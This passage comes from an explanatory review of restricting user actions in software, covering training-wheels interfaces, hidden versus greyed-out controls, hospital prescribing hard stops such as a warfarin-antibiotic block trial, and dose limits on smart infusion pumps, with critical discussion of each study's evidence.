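In the first task, people with the minimal interface found commands significantly faster than people with the full one. If a step took more than two minutes, the experimenter showed the person how to do it. This never happened with the minimal interface, but happened an average of 1.6 times per person with the full one. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of steps they completed wrongly, which averaged 1.8 in the first task. Removing commands therefore helped people who would otherwise have got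 stuck, but did not measurably improve their accuracy on the steps they finished alone.

However, the minimal group scored less than half as much as the full group on awareness. Much of the gap came from the invented functions. The minimal group recognised 10 percentage points fewer of the real functions and claimed to remember 14 points more of the invented ones. The list had only five invented functions, so the 14-point difference amounts to less than one item per person, and the size of the reduction in awareness is uncertain.

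It also had no visible effect on later work. In the second task, all three groups took about the same time on the 18 advanced commands and on the basic commands they had used before. Findlater and McGrenere suspect that the experiment was too small to detect an effect of awareness on the advanced commands. That is plausible with ten people per group, but the small sample also makes the similar times on the basic commands only weak evidence that restriction does no harm later.

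### Menus that adapt themselves and menus the user adapts

In the PowerPoint experiment, the researchers decided which commands to hide and when to bring them back. *An Evaluation of a Multiple Interface Design Solution for Bloated Software* (McGrenere, Baecker and Booth, 2002) compared two other arrangements. One was the adaptive menus in Microsoft Word 2000, which at first showed only some of their items. The rest appeared if the user waited a few seconds or clicked an arrow. Word added an item to the short menu when the user chose it, and removed it after a period without use.

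The alternative was a prototype with two interfaces and a button to switch between them. One was the full version of Word. The other started with only six functions, and users added any others they wanted.

Twenty regular Word users worked with the prototype for four weeks and then went back to Word's self-adapting menus. On average, they rated the prototype as easier to navigate and better for learning the available features. Thirteen ranked it first, ahead of Word with or without adapting menus. Of the 19 people with complete records, 14 spent at least half their time in the interface they had built.

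Six of the seven people who did not prefer the prototype grew frustrated with the time it took to add functions and gave up. With the self-adapting menus, seven of the 20 participants did not know that the short menus were adapting to them, so commands seemed to come and go for no reason.

All participants used the two versions in the same order, which could have affected the ratings. But ratings for navigation and control fell again when the old menus returned, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the preference. The study did not measure whether people made fewer errors. The prototype also did not block any functions, because users could always switch to the full version with one click. The study therefore supports letting experienced users simplify their own screens, but it did not test withholding functions they might misuse.

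### Greyed-out and hidden controls

Greying out a function, unlike hiding it, lets users learn that it exists and where it is. Carroll's Training System left blocked functions looking normal, so users had to choose one to find out that it was unavailable.

Hiding functions makes the remaining ones easier to find because there are fewer to search through. Greying them out should make the later move to the full system easier because nothing changes place. People who used the marked version of PowerPoint found the move easier than people who used the minimal one. Their awareness score was also twice as high, but this difference was not statistically significant.

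They still disliked the marked version, and felt more overwhelmed by the menus than the minimal group did. This may be due to the version's design more than to greying out in general. The researchers could not change the text of a blocked menu item in PowerPoint, so they could only fade its icon and add the "x". Ordinary greying also dims the words, which lets people skip an item without reading it.

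Munir and Murano (2023), in *The Usability of Hidden Functional Elements in Mobile User Interfaces*, compared two versions of a camera app, one that showed all the controls and one that hid them. Twenty people who were used to phone cameras performed five tasks with each version, such as zooming and turning off the flash. Out of 100 attempts with each version, participants failed 15 with the hidden controls and none with the visible ones. They were also significantly slower with the hidden controls, and 80 per cent preferred the visible ones.

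Munir and Murano do not say whether they varied which version people used first. If everyone started with the hidden controls, practice would have helped them in the second version, but probably not enough to explain 15 failures with the hidden controls and none with the visible ones in tasks this simple. Hiding the controls was enough to stop some people, even though the app allowed all five actions.

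For safety, greying out a function is usually better than hiding it if the user may need it later or should know whom to ask for it. Hiding is better if the user will never need the function and it would only clutter the screen. Carroll also hoped that if blocked functions stayed visible, learners who had harmlessly tried them would want to use them once they were available, but he had not tested this.

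### From office software to dangerous systems

The results apply best to trainees. Someone learning to run an infusion pump or a chemical plant can also open the wrong function and get lost, and there is more reason to block that function because the error could hurt someone. Designers can also use the same method of watching beginners, listing their worst errors and blocking those.

The size of the benefit in these studies cannot be used to estimate how much hiding functions would reduce harm, because none of them measured harm. Their participants lost time or failed to finish a task. Dangerous errors are also usually rare, and these experiments were too small to measure rare events. If 30 people use an interface and none of them makes a particular error, its true rate could still be almost one in ten, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

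The case for hiding functions is weaker for experienced operators. They need more of the system's functions, so hiding some blocks more correct actions, and they are less likely than beginners to choose a function out of ignorance. More of their errors are likely to be slips with commands they use every day, which a training-wheels design leaves available. An interface for experts would have to block an action only in the situations where it is dangerous, as a prescribing screen can block daily doses of methotrexate.

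Hiding functions because people rarely use them also makes less sense in a dangerous system. Nielsen recommends this for ordinary software, and the minimal version of PowerPoint worked this way. But an emergency shutdown is among a plant's least used controls, and operators must be able to find it at once. Nielsen makes an exception for alarms and for information that people need before committing to a decision, which he thinks should always stay in view. Emergency controls need the same exception. Being unaware of a hidden function is also more serious in a plant, where an operator may not know how to stop a leak, than in PowerPoint, where a user may produce a duller presentation.

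Somebody also has to decide when a trainee is ready for the full system. The researchers decided this in the PowerPoint experiment, and they also told users when to switch in the one case of switching that Carroll describes, so neither experiment shows whether learners can judge this for themselves. Carroll notes that even experienced users often settle for a few familiar functions and never master the rest.

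Trainees may also come to rely on the block. Someone who has only used a machine that blocks a dangerous setting might try that setting on an older machine that allows it. Carroll concluded that punishing errors has no useful role in an interface, because people who experienced the consequences of their errors learned less. That is persuasive for a word processor, where the consequence was a confusing detour. His learners also got better at avoiding errors that the system did not block, which is mildly reassuring, but they were typing letters, which is much less dangerous than operating such a machine.

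## Blocking and narrowing orders in hospital prescribing

Whether a hospital drug order is dangerous often depends on the patient. A drug that would injure one person may be the right treatment for another, so a useful restriction has to take the patient into account.

In a hospital with electronic ordering, a prescriber opens a patient's record, searches for a drug by name and picks an entry from a list. The prescriber then enters the dose, route, frequency and duration in a form, which often has some fields already filled in. When the prescriber signs the order, the software compares it with the patient's allergies, other drugs and test results, and may show an alert. A pharmacist usually reviews the order before a nurse gives the drug.

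A hospital can limit the options a prescriber sees, set a default value or block the finished order. A 2017 North Carolina law limits a first opioid prescription to five days' supply for acute pain and seven days' after surgery. For acute pain, for example, an ordering system could offer only durations of up to five days, fill in five days and let the prescriber change it, or accept any number and then refuse the signed order if it exceeds five days.

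With any of these designs, the software has to identify which orders the law covers. The limit applies only to patients who are new to opioids, and a second prescription can be of any length. Software that treated a second prescription as a first would block a lawful order. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* reports that prescribers were already concerned about managing patients' pain adequately under the law.

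### Choosing the disease before the drug

A drug's indication is the condition for which a patient takes it. Ordering systems normally ask for the drug first and may not ask for the indication. In indication-based prescribing, the prescriber enters the condition first, and the software narrows the list to drugs that treat it.

Garabedian, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of a Prototype for Indications-Based Prescribing With 2 Commercial Prescribing Systems*, tested a prototype that lists drugs for the condition a prescriber enters. For gout, for instance, it shows suggested drugs in green, alternatives in yellow and drugs it does not recommend for this patient in red. A drug may be red because of an allergy, poor kidney function or the patient's insurance rules. Choosing a drug opens a form with the usual dose and frequency for that condition and patient already filled in. The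 red drugs stay on the list, and prescribers can also search for a drug by name and enter the condition afterwards.

Thirty doctors and two physician assistants each ordered treatment for eight invented patients, four with the prototype and four with the commercial system they used at work. Pharmacists who did not know which system each order came from found errors in 7 of the 128 orders from the prototype and 38 of the 128 from the commercial systems. The prototype was also faster, averaging 1.8 minutes per case, against 3.4 and 2.9 for the two commercial systems.

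The errors included wrong doses, routes and durations, and treatments that lacked a necessary drug. Prefilling the correct values on the form would prevent many of these errors even without shortening the list of drugs. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of narrowing the list from the effect of good defaults.

In two of the cases, prescribers could easily confuse drugs with similar names, such as hydroxyzine, which treats itching, and hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. A list of treatments for itching should make that error unlikely, because it would not include hydralazine. But only four such errors occurred in the test, one with the prototype and three with the commercial systems, too few to show a difference.

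A bigger limitation is that Garabedian and colleagues built the prototype around the same eight cases they used to test it. They had prepared suitable recommendations for every test patient, which would be much harder to do for all the patients in a hospital. The prototype also made people less likely to consult an outside reference, which they did in 38 of 128 cases with the prototype and 74 of 128 with the commercial systems. This saves time when the recommendations are right but makes people less likely to notice a wrong one.

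Feather, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool*, tested a different kind of prescribing aid, Touchdose, at a group of London hospitals. The prescriber enters a drug and an indication, and Touchdose uses a standard British drug reference to calculate a dose for the patient. It can also search for drugs by indication, but none of the participants used that function, so Touchdose suggested doses without hiding any drugs from them.

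The participants were 20 doctors and four pharmacists who regularly prescribed for hospital patients. They ranged from a doctor in the first year after qualifying to a consultant. Each prescribed for ten invented patients, five with Touchdose and five with the hospital's usual resources. The researchers randomised which came first. Participants read each case on paper, worked out the dose and typed the order into the hospital's system.

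With the usual resources, 34 of 120 orders contained at least one error, compared with 8 of 120 with Touchdose (odds ratio 0.18, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.41). Most of the difference was in dosing errors. Feather and colleagues counted a dose as wrong if it was more than 10 per cent outside the recommended range, and these errors fell from 31 to 8. Doses more than 25 per cent outside the range fell from 22 to 6.

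| | Garabedian and colleagues | Feather and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 32 | 24 |
| What the tool offered | Drugs ranked by suitability, with order details filled in | A dose for the drug the prescriber had chosen |
| Drugs removed | None | None |
| Orders with errors, usual system | 38 of 128 | 34 of 120 |
| Orders with errors, new tool | 7 of 128 | 8 of 120 |

Five of the eight faulty orders with Touchdose occurred because the prescriber missed a detail about the patient in the written case. A sixth occurred because the prescriber opened the wrong patient's record. Software that read patient details from the record could avoid some of these errors, but several participants distrusted the record. One described recorded weights as "often massively wrong", and a tool that relied on a wrong weight would calculate a wrong dose.

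The test is good evidence that Touchdose helps people work out unfamiliar doses, but it does not show how many patients the tool would protect. Feather and colleagues chose less common drugs so that participants could not rely on memory, and no pharmacist checked the orders, though one usually would on a ward. Their error categories did not include choosing the wrong drug. They had also developed the tool. The pharmacists who judged the errors did not know which orders were made with Touchdose, but the researcher who selected possible errors for them had run the sessions.

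Both experiments therefore support suggesting good orders, but neither tested removing bad ones. A version of Garabedian and colleagues' prototype that removed the red drugs might prevent more errors, but it could also leave a doctor without a drug the patient needed, especially when the diagnosis is uncertain. According to *What do Australian consumers, pharmacists and prescribers think about documenting indications*, prescribers sometimes start a drug without a definite diagnosis. If the software showed only treatments for a confirmed condition, they might have to enter a diagnosis they did not believe.

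### Order sets and preference lists

Hospitals and clinics already narrow choices in simpler ways, with order sets and preference lists. An order set is a group of orders prepared for a condition or procedure, from which the prescriber selects what the patient needs. A preference list is a collection of bookmarked orders. Leaving a test or drug off these lists makes it less convenient to order, but prescribers can usually still find it by searching. The lists are easier to maintain than a system that ranks every drug for every patient.

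Most of the evidence on blocking and narrowing orders concerns low-value care (care with little or no health benefit), such as antibiotics for a viral infection. Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, reviewed 50 studies of attempts to reduce low-value care in primary care.

Order sets and preference lists reduced low-value care in 5 of the 13 studies that used them. Three others had mixed results, three found no effect, and two had no significance test or no quantitative results. Alerts reduced low-value care in 12 of 28 studies. Five others had mixed results, five found no effect, and six had no significance test or no quantitative results. Among the studies that tested for significance, order sets and preference lists reduced low-value care in 5 of 11, and alerts did so in 12 of 22.

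That difference is too small to favour either method. Clinics also combined the software with other measures, such as teaching staff and giving them feedback on their prescribing, which may account for some of the improvement. Hospitals have more reason to try a block for dangerous orders, because a list that fails to prevent a tenfold overdose may kill someone, whereas an unnecessary scan wastes money.

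### A block on two drugs

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned prescribers who ordered the two together, but some clinicians kept ordering the combination. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial, first published in 2010, in which Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues tested a stronger measure.

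The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to a new block or to the existing phone calls. Nearly all were resident physicians, and the rest were nurse practitioners. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that the final analysis included 1,971 of the clinicians. The block took effect if a clinician ordered both drugs at once, or ordered one for a patient already taking the other. The clinician then saw a message that the system could not process the order because of a significant interaction. The instructions were to discontinue the antibiotic if ordering warfarin, and to phone the pharmacy if the antibiotic was urgently needed.

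The only way to pass the block without a pharmacist was to enter that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weakened immune systems. Clinicians did this for only seven alerts. The researchers called the design a "nearly hard stop", and Penn Medicine, the university's health system, described the override as deliberately inconvenient.

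The university's ethics board at first questioned the trial because the block seemed so certain to work that denying it to the control group might be unethical. It eventually approved the trial on condition that the researchers checked for harm every month.

The block changed what clinicians did. They gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 per cent). In the control group, the researchers counted 148 orders that would have triggered an alert, and clinicians gave the desired response for 20 of them (13.5 per cent). Clinicians responded best in the first three months. The effect then declined steadily, but the groups still differed at the end.

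The block roughly halved the unadjusted share of clinicians who reordered the drug, from 86 to 43 per cent. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians with the block were 88 per cent less likely to reorder it, but this exaggerates the effect because the figure is a reduction in the odds after statistical adjustment. The 342 alerts and would-be alerts involved only 100 clinicians and 96 patients, so the trial was much smaller in practice than the number of participants suggests.

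After six months, the ethics board stopped the trial early because the block had disrupted the treatment of four patients. One patient received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others received warfarin one day and three days late. The researchers found no infection or clot in these patients' records that the delays could have caused.

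### A blocked order that counts as a success

The trial could meet its goal while endangering patients because the researchers counted a response as desired whenever a clinician did not reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes. They therefore counted both a doctor who recognised the danger and chose a different antibiotic, and a doctor whose patient urgently needed the blocked drug but who gave up, or meant to phone the pharmacy later and forgot.

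Some of the apparent failures may also have been correct responses. HealthExec reports that 78 of the 83 reorders by clinicians with the block were for warfarin. The alert's instructions in these cases were to stop the antibiotic, after which the system would process the warfarin. Any clinicians who did this and then reordered the warfarin had followed the instructions, but would count as failures under a literal reading of the definition.

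The ten-minute limit may also have favoured the block. A window appears immediately, while a pharmacist may take longer than ten minutes to notice an order and phone the prescriber. If the prescriber cancelled the order after that call, the measure would not count the cancellation.

Orders for 52 patients triggered the block, which delayed or prevented treatment for four of them, or about one in 13. The results don't show whether fewer patients bled. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, and that finding out would require reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs.

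These wrongful blocks happened even though the interaction is well established. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year at its hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. The combination is dangerous, but going without one of the drugs is sometimes more dangerous.

A phone line to the pharmacy should have made wrongful blocks brief, but it only helped if the prescriber called. After the trial, pharmacists instead called prescribers who ordered both drugs. This seems better because a busy doctor can forget about a blocked order, whereas the pharmacist has a reason to follow it up. A hospital could combine the two methods by holding the order and automatically sending it to a pharmacist.

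### Hard stops compared with soft stops

Strom's trial tested only one rule, but Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of hard stops covering many rules. Of the studies that measured process outcomes, meaning what clinicians did, 88 per cent found an improvement, as did 79 per cent of those that measured patients' health. A news report on the review, TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, gives these percentages the other way round, and elsewhere puts the share for patients' health at half.

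Whichever figure is correct, the share of studies with an improvement does not show how large the improvements were. TechTarget mentions some that matter to patients, such as fewer blood clots in trauma patients, fewer allergic-type reactions to drugs and better detection of ankle fractures. Others mainly reduced waste, such as unnecessary MRI scans for back pain.

Only four studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops, and three of them favoured hard stops. In one of these, hard stops saved significantly more money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. The fourth study concerned reminders to renew orders for physically restraining a patient. Both kinds of alert were better than no alert, but staff renewed the orders no faster with one kind than with the other.

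Unsurprisingly, people change their orders more often when the software leaves them little choice. It matters more whether hard stops also cause more harm, for example by delaying treatment, but none of the studies compared rates of adverse events between the two kinds of alert.

Ten studies in the review reported on users' experience, and three found that clinicians disliked the hard stops and avoided them. In one, a hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could complete a note. They recorded it no more often than before, and some stopped using the template. In another, the researchers suspected staff were entering false values to stay below the threshold for the block. In the third, many doctors clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this produced contradictory records.

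False entries can cause further errors because other safety rules use the same records. A falsified weight or test result may satisfy one check and then lead the software to calculate the wrong dose of another drug. The hospitals where clinicians accepted hard stops had generally involved clinicians in the design and responded quickly to their complaints. Researchers in one study thought clinicians tolerated the hard stops because they rarely encountered them.

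### Which rules work best

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviews 69 studies, 58 of which reported better prescribing. Improvement was less common in the randomised trials (8 of 13) than in the other, less rigorous studies (50 of 56), most of which compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced an alert. In such comparisons, the effects of other changes, such as new guidelines or a different season, can look like effects of the alert. Only 12 of the 56 studies took account of the season.

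Most of the studies did not measure whether patients were better off. Of the 11 that did, seven found a benefit, including fewer falls and shorter hospital stays, and two found no significant effect. The other two were Strom's trial, which the review lists as a success for prescribing but not for patients, and a study of an alert that aimed to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics after heart surgery. Surgical wound infections rose after the hospital introduced that alert, although the researchers considered the rate acceptable.

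The review separates alerts that interrupt the user from those that do not, but does not separate hard stops from soft ones. It is more useful for comparing the rules that trigger alerts. In 43 studies, the results could be linked to a particular type of rule.

| Type of rule | Example of an order that triggers it | Studies that found better prescribing |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | Penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy | 4 of 4 |
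| Formulary | A drug outside the hospital's approved list | 8 of 9 |
| Dose range | Ten times the usual dose | 6 of 7 |
| Laboratory result | A drug that is unsafe with the patient's kidney function | 9 of 11 |
| Interaction between drugs | Warfarin with an antibiotic that increases bleeding | 5 of 10 |
| Interaction with a disease | A drug that could worsen the patient's asthma | 4 of 8 |

The numbers are small and few of these studies were randomised, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Software can easily check whether a dose is ten times too high or a drug is missing from an approved list. Whether two drugs are too dangerous to combine depends on how ill the patient is, what the alternatives are and how closely staff can monitor the patient. Much of that information may be missing from the record or stored in a form that software can't use.

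If this explanation is correct, hard stops are better suited to extreme doses than to most drug interactions. The same reasoning applies to limits on the doses nurses can program into infusion pumps. But even a simple rule can depend on inaccurate data. Many patients with a recorded penicillin allergy can take penicillin safely, so a hard stop based on the record would deny some of them the best treatment.

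### Overridden warnings and inaccurate rules

The usual argument for hard stops is that clinicians override warnings at a high rate. Hospitals often attribute this to alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention to alerts because they see too many, or too many irrelevant ones. If they are right, a hard stop would protect patients from errors that a fatigued clinician would make by clicking past a warning.

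A high override rate does not prove that clinicians are ignoring good advice, because the alerts themselves may be poor. To tell the difference, a hospital needs to know how often clinicians override alerts inappropriately. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues) examined 22 systematic reviews published up to 2024, and only three reported that figure. Only one gave a measurable definition of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts.

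Ray and colleagues suggest checking whether clinicians still read alerts by comparing how often they override each type. Clinicians who no longer read them should override every type at about the same rate. In a study they cite, the rates varied considerably. Clinicians were most likely to be wrong when they overrode alerts about drug interactions, but these were not the alerts they overrode most often. They may have read these alerts and underestimated the danger. If so, explaining the danger more clearly could help more than reducing the number of alerts.

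Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from a baseline. In Strom's trial, the desired response similarly declined after three months. This may mean people can grow used to blocks as well as warnings, although the trial's measure did not distinguish appropriate responses from wrongful blocks.

Hard stops are risky when the rules behind them are poor. In an invented example, a rule flags 100 orders, of which 10 are errors and 90 are correct. Clinicians have stopped reading the warning and override it 90 per cent of the time for errors and correct orders alike, so it stops one error and nine correct orders. A hard stop that nobody can override would block all 100 orders, preventing nine more errors than the warning but also blocking 81 more correct orders.

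Now suppose the rule is much more accurate, so that 90 of the 100 flagged orders are errors. If clinicians still override 90 per cent of the warnings, replacing the warning with a hard stop would prevent 81 more errors and block nine more correct orders. As in the decision rule above, whether a hard stop is worthwhile in either case depends on the harm from the errors and from blocking correct orders, but the trade-off is much better with the more accurate rule.

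Clinicians probably override warnings because the rules are inaccurate, so the alerts they override most are often the worst candidates for a hard stop, even though a high override rate may seem to call for one. If a rule were right nine times in ten, clinicians would probably pay more attention to its warnings, and a hard stop would add less benefit. Hard stops are most useful when a rule is accurate but clinicians miss its warnings among many inaccurate ones. In that case, the hospital should also remove the inaccurate warnings.

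Before a rule blocks any orders, a hospital can check the rule's accuracy by running it silently. The software records which orders it would have stopped while clinicians carry on as usual, and pharmacists then review those orders. Strom's control group shows that this is feasible, since the researchers identified 148 orders that would have triggered an alert. Reviewing similar orders before the trial might have shown how often patients needed both drugs, without delaying anyone's treatment.

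## Limits on the values an operator can enter

A correct order can still harm a patient if the nurse types the wrong number. Hospitals give many drugs through an infusion pump, which pushes fluid into a vein at a set rate for hours or days. On a conventional pump the nurse enters that rate in millilitres per hour, and the pump cannot detect whether 50 should have been 5. A smart pump holds a drug library, which lists drugs with their usual concentrations and the doses the hospital considers safe. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 89.5 per cent of US hospitals reported using smart pumps in 2018.

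### How the pump checks a dose

Libraries usually have separate limits for each type of ward, because a dose that suits an adult in intensive care could kill a newborn. The nurse picks the drug and its concentration from the library, and the pump loads the dose range for that drug. The nurse then enters the dose, along with the patient's weight if the dose depends on it, and the pump calculates the flow rate. If the dose is outside the soft limit, the pump shows a warning, which the nurse can dismiss. If it is outside the hard limit, the infusion cannot start until the nurse enters a different dose or leaves the library. The set of available actions, A, is therefore a range of numbers that changes with the drug and the ward.

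A hospital in Bogotá set its hard limit for midazolam, a sedative, at 15 mg an hour (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*). Suppose a doctor orders 5 mg an hour and the nurse types an extra zero, entering 50. The pump won't run because 50 is above the hard limit. A conventional pump would run at that rate and give the patient ten times the ordered dose.

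The same slip can get through if the correct dose is low. If the order is for 1 mg an hour and the nurse enters 10, the pump only shows a warning. If the order is for 0.5 mg and the nurse enters 5, nothing happens at all. In general, an error that multiplies a dose d by k exceeds a hard limit U only if

kd > U, or d > U/k.

With a limit of 15 mg an hour, the pump blocks tenfold errors only when the correct dose is above 1.5 mg an hour, and doubled doses only when it is above 7.5 mg an hour. A limit set for the whole ward therefore gives the least protection to patients who need low doses.

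Some pumps also compare a new rate with the current one and warn the nurse if the change exceeds a set percentage. The warning would catch a jump from 0.5 to 5 mg if the infusion was already running. But nurses often have good reason to change a rate sharply while adjusting a drug to the patient's response. In the data that Souza and colleagues analysed, nurses overrode 97.8 per cent of these warnings.

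### Errors that stay within the limits

Limits don't catch the many errors that leave the entered dose within the allowed range. A nurse who types 7 instead of 5 for midazolam has still entered a dose within the range, as has one who enters the correct dose but connects the pump to the wrong patient. If the nurse selects midazolam but hangs a bag of another drug, the pump applies the limits for midazolam because it has no information about what is in the bag.

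If a bag contains a stronger solution than the pump is set for, the true dose can exceed the hard limit unnoticed. A pump set to give 5 mg an hour from a bag containing 1 mg per millilitre runs at 5 ml an hour. If the bag actually contains 5 mg per millilitre, the patient receives 25 mg an hour while the screen shows 5 mg an hour.

Researchers disagree about how many errors the limits could prevent. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites an audit of conventional pumps by Husch and colleagues, who found 37 infusions running at the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong drug. They estimated that smart pumps without links to other hospital systems would have prevented only one of these errors. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* cites a much higher estimate, in which the software alone can avert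 28 per cent of errors with intravenous drugs. Part of the gap may come from what the researchers counted. An auditor who compares pumps with orders will record a rate of 110 ml an hour instead of 100 as an error, but no sensible limit would block it.

These shares understate the value of the limits if the few errors the limits catch are the deadliest. A tenfold overdose of a sedative can stop a patient's breathing, while a 10 per cent overdose usually does little harm.

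### Hard and soft limits on a simulated ward

*The impact of traditional and smart pump infusion technology* (Trbovich, Pinkney and Cafazzo, 2010) compared the two kinds of limit directly. Nurses gave intravenous drugs on a realistic simulated ward, using a traditional pump, a smart pump and a smart pump with a barcode reader. The researchers built errors into the tasks and recorded how often the nurses corrected them.

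| Error built into the task | Traditional pump | Smart pump | Smart pump with barcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose beyond the hard limit | 38% | 75% | 79% |
| Dose beyond the soft limit only | No difference between pumps | No difference between pumps | No difference between pumps |
| Wrong patient | 46% | 58% | 88% |
| Wrong drug | About 60% | About 60% | About 60% |

Hard limits doubled the share of nurses who corrected the dose, while soft limits made no detectable difference. Because the same nurses used all three pumps, differences in skill between nurses cannot explain these results. The barcode reader helped most with wrong-patient errors, which no dose limit can detect.

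A quarter of the nurses using the smart pump still did not correct a dose beyond its hard limit. A hard limit is meant to block such doses, so some nurses presumably ran the infusion without the drug library's limits. Trbovich and colleagues also found that nurses programmed all the pumps less accurately when they had to convert units themselves.

A simulation is the only practical way to test every nurse on the same dangerous error, but it probably makes nurses more attentive than usual. It also contains far more errors than a real shift, so alert fatigue is likely to be worse on a real ward.

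### Adding hard limits in real hospitals

Vasopressors raise dangerously low blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. *Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* (Vadiei, Shuman and colleagues, 2017) studied five hospitals in one network that added upper hard limits for these drugs to pumps that already had soft limits. It examined 65,680 pump entries from April 2013 to May 2014.

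| | Before hard limits | After hard limits |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 19,377 | 46,303 |
| Entries that triggered an alert | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Alerts that were effective | 23.0% | 37.3% |
| Average excess over the soft limit | 188% | 95% |

Vadiei and colleagues count each effective alert as a prevented error. By that measure, the pumps prevented about 11 errors per thousand entries before the change and 15 after it. The average dose above the soft limit fell from nearly three times the limit to nearly twice the limit.

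This was a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so other changes could explain some of the improvement. More seriously, a hard limit improves both measures almost automatically. Nurses cannot override the alert, so it will look effective, and the highest doses disappear from the average because the pump no longer accepts them. Neither measure shows whether a blocked dose was a typing error or a doctor's decision to give a patient in severe shock an unusually high dose.

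Souza and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in a larger analysis, which covered 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020, all on one type of pump. They work for Baxter, which sells infusion pumps. Nurses overrode about 93 per cent of soft-limit alerts. Hard limits triggered far fewer alerts than soft limits but accounted for 68 per cent of the "good catches", alerts after which somebody changed the settings.

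But the study counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch. Under its definition, a nurse can respond to a hard limit by entering another dose or by leaving the library, and a patient whose nurse leaves the library may still get the blocked dose. The pumps recorded about 290,000 hard-limit alerts and 542,000 infusions outside the library. The data don't show how many of those infusions followed a blocked entry.

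Hard limits may stop deliberate entries as well as slips. At the Bogotá hospital, the limit for noradrenaline, a vasopressor, was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the pumps blocked entries from 0.9 to 280. The highest entry was 350 times the limit, so it was almost certainly a slip, but an entry of 0.9 may well have been deliberate.

Under the decision rule above, the two entries should be treated differently because the probability of an error, p, rises with the distance from the usual dose. The hard limit should be set at the dose where p passes B/(B + H), and a soft limit can cover the doses just below it. For a vasopressor, B is large because a patient in shock may die without enough of the drug. This is a reason to set the hard limit high, though it would still stop an entry of 280.

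The hard limit for midazolam at the same hospital may have been set at the wrong value. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues list 735 hard-limit blocks in 591 midazolam infusions in 2023, more than one per infusion. Noradrenaline had only 270 blocks in 1,920 infusions. Slips are unlikely to be that common with one drug. Nurses may have repeatedly tried to give doses that doctors wanted, or briefly raised the rate to give a restless patient extra sedation. The highest blocked entry, 200 mg an hour, was still worth stopping.

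A hospital can find such problems by testing the limits before the pumps reach the ward. In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, a study in a neonatal intensive care unit, researchers programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg. They entered correct rates, rates that were two, five and ten times too high, and rates meant for other drugs. A test like this shows which errors a proposed limit would miss and whether the limit would interrupt correct treatment.

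### Infusions outside the library

The limits do nothing if the nurse programs the pump in basic mode, entering only a flow rate as on a conventional pump. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, describes in *Sentinel Event Alert 63* a nurse on a busy ward who did this, entered the wrong rate and seriously injured the patient. The alert also cites a 2016 study in which bypassing the smart pump or its library accounted for about 10 per cent of all errors and policy violations in giving infusions.

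The share of infusions that nurses program with the library varies widely. ISMP's target is more than 95 per cent. The hospitals in Souza and colleagues' study averaged 95.9 per cent, but they had all joined a programme to monitor their pumps, so they may have been unusually conscientious. The Bogotá hospital reached 66 per cent in its first year. Staff at the University of California, San Francisco, reported in a proposal that the share there was 19.5 per cent for one type of pump over three months.

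These differences limit what even a perfect library can achieve. Suppose the limits can catch 28 per cent of errors when nurses use the library, and errors are equally common with and without it. The limits can then catch 13 per cent of all errors if nurses use the library for 46 per cent of infusions, and 22 per cent if they use it for 78 per cent. The true figures will be lower if nurses tend to bypass the library after a hard limit stops them, because the most extreme doses would then run without any check.

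*Optimizing the Use of Dose Error Reduction Software on Intravenous Infusion Pumps* (Hughes, Cole and colleagues, 2024) describes how a children's hospital raised use of its pumps' drug library from 46 to 78 per cent over 25 months. Staff updated the library, trained nurses and reported each unit's rate of use. Updating the library had the largest effect on both use and the number of alerts. Alerts fell from 15.9 per 100 infusions to 6.4 after the first round of changes, and later to 3.9. The hospital gained protection while reducing interruptions, presumably because the old library had triggered many pointless alerts. The study did not measure whether children suffered fewer errors.

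Nurses often run infusions without the library because it does not contain what they need. Richtlijnendatabase's *Leidraad Infusietechnologie 2026*, a Dutch guideline on infusion technology, summarises a study of 16 English hospitals by Lyons and colleagues. Of 640 infusions on smart pumps, 356 used the library. For another 215, the drug was not listed, and staff bypassed the library in only 67 cases where the drug was listed. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports a similar but smaller problem. Nurses ran 11 to 16 per cent of infusions in basic mode and said the library had too few of the fluids they used.

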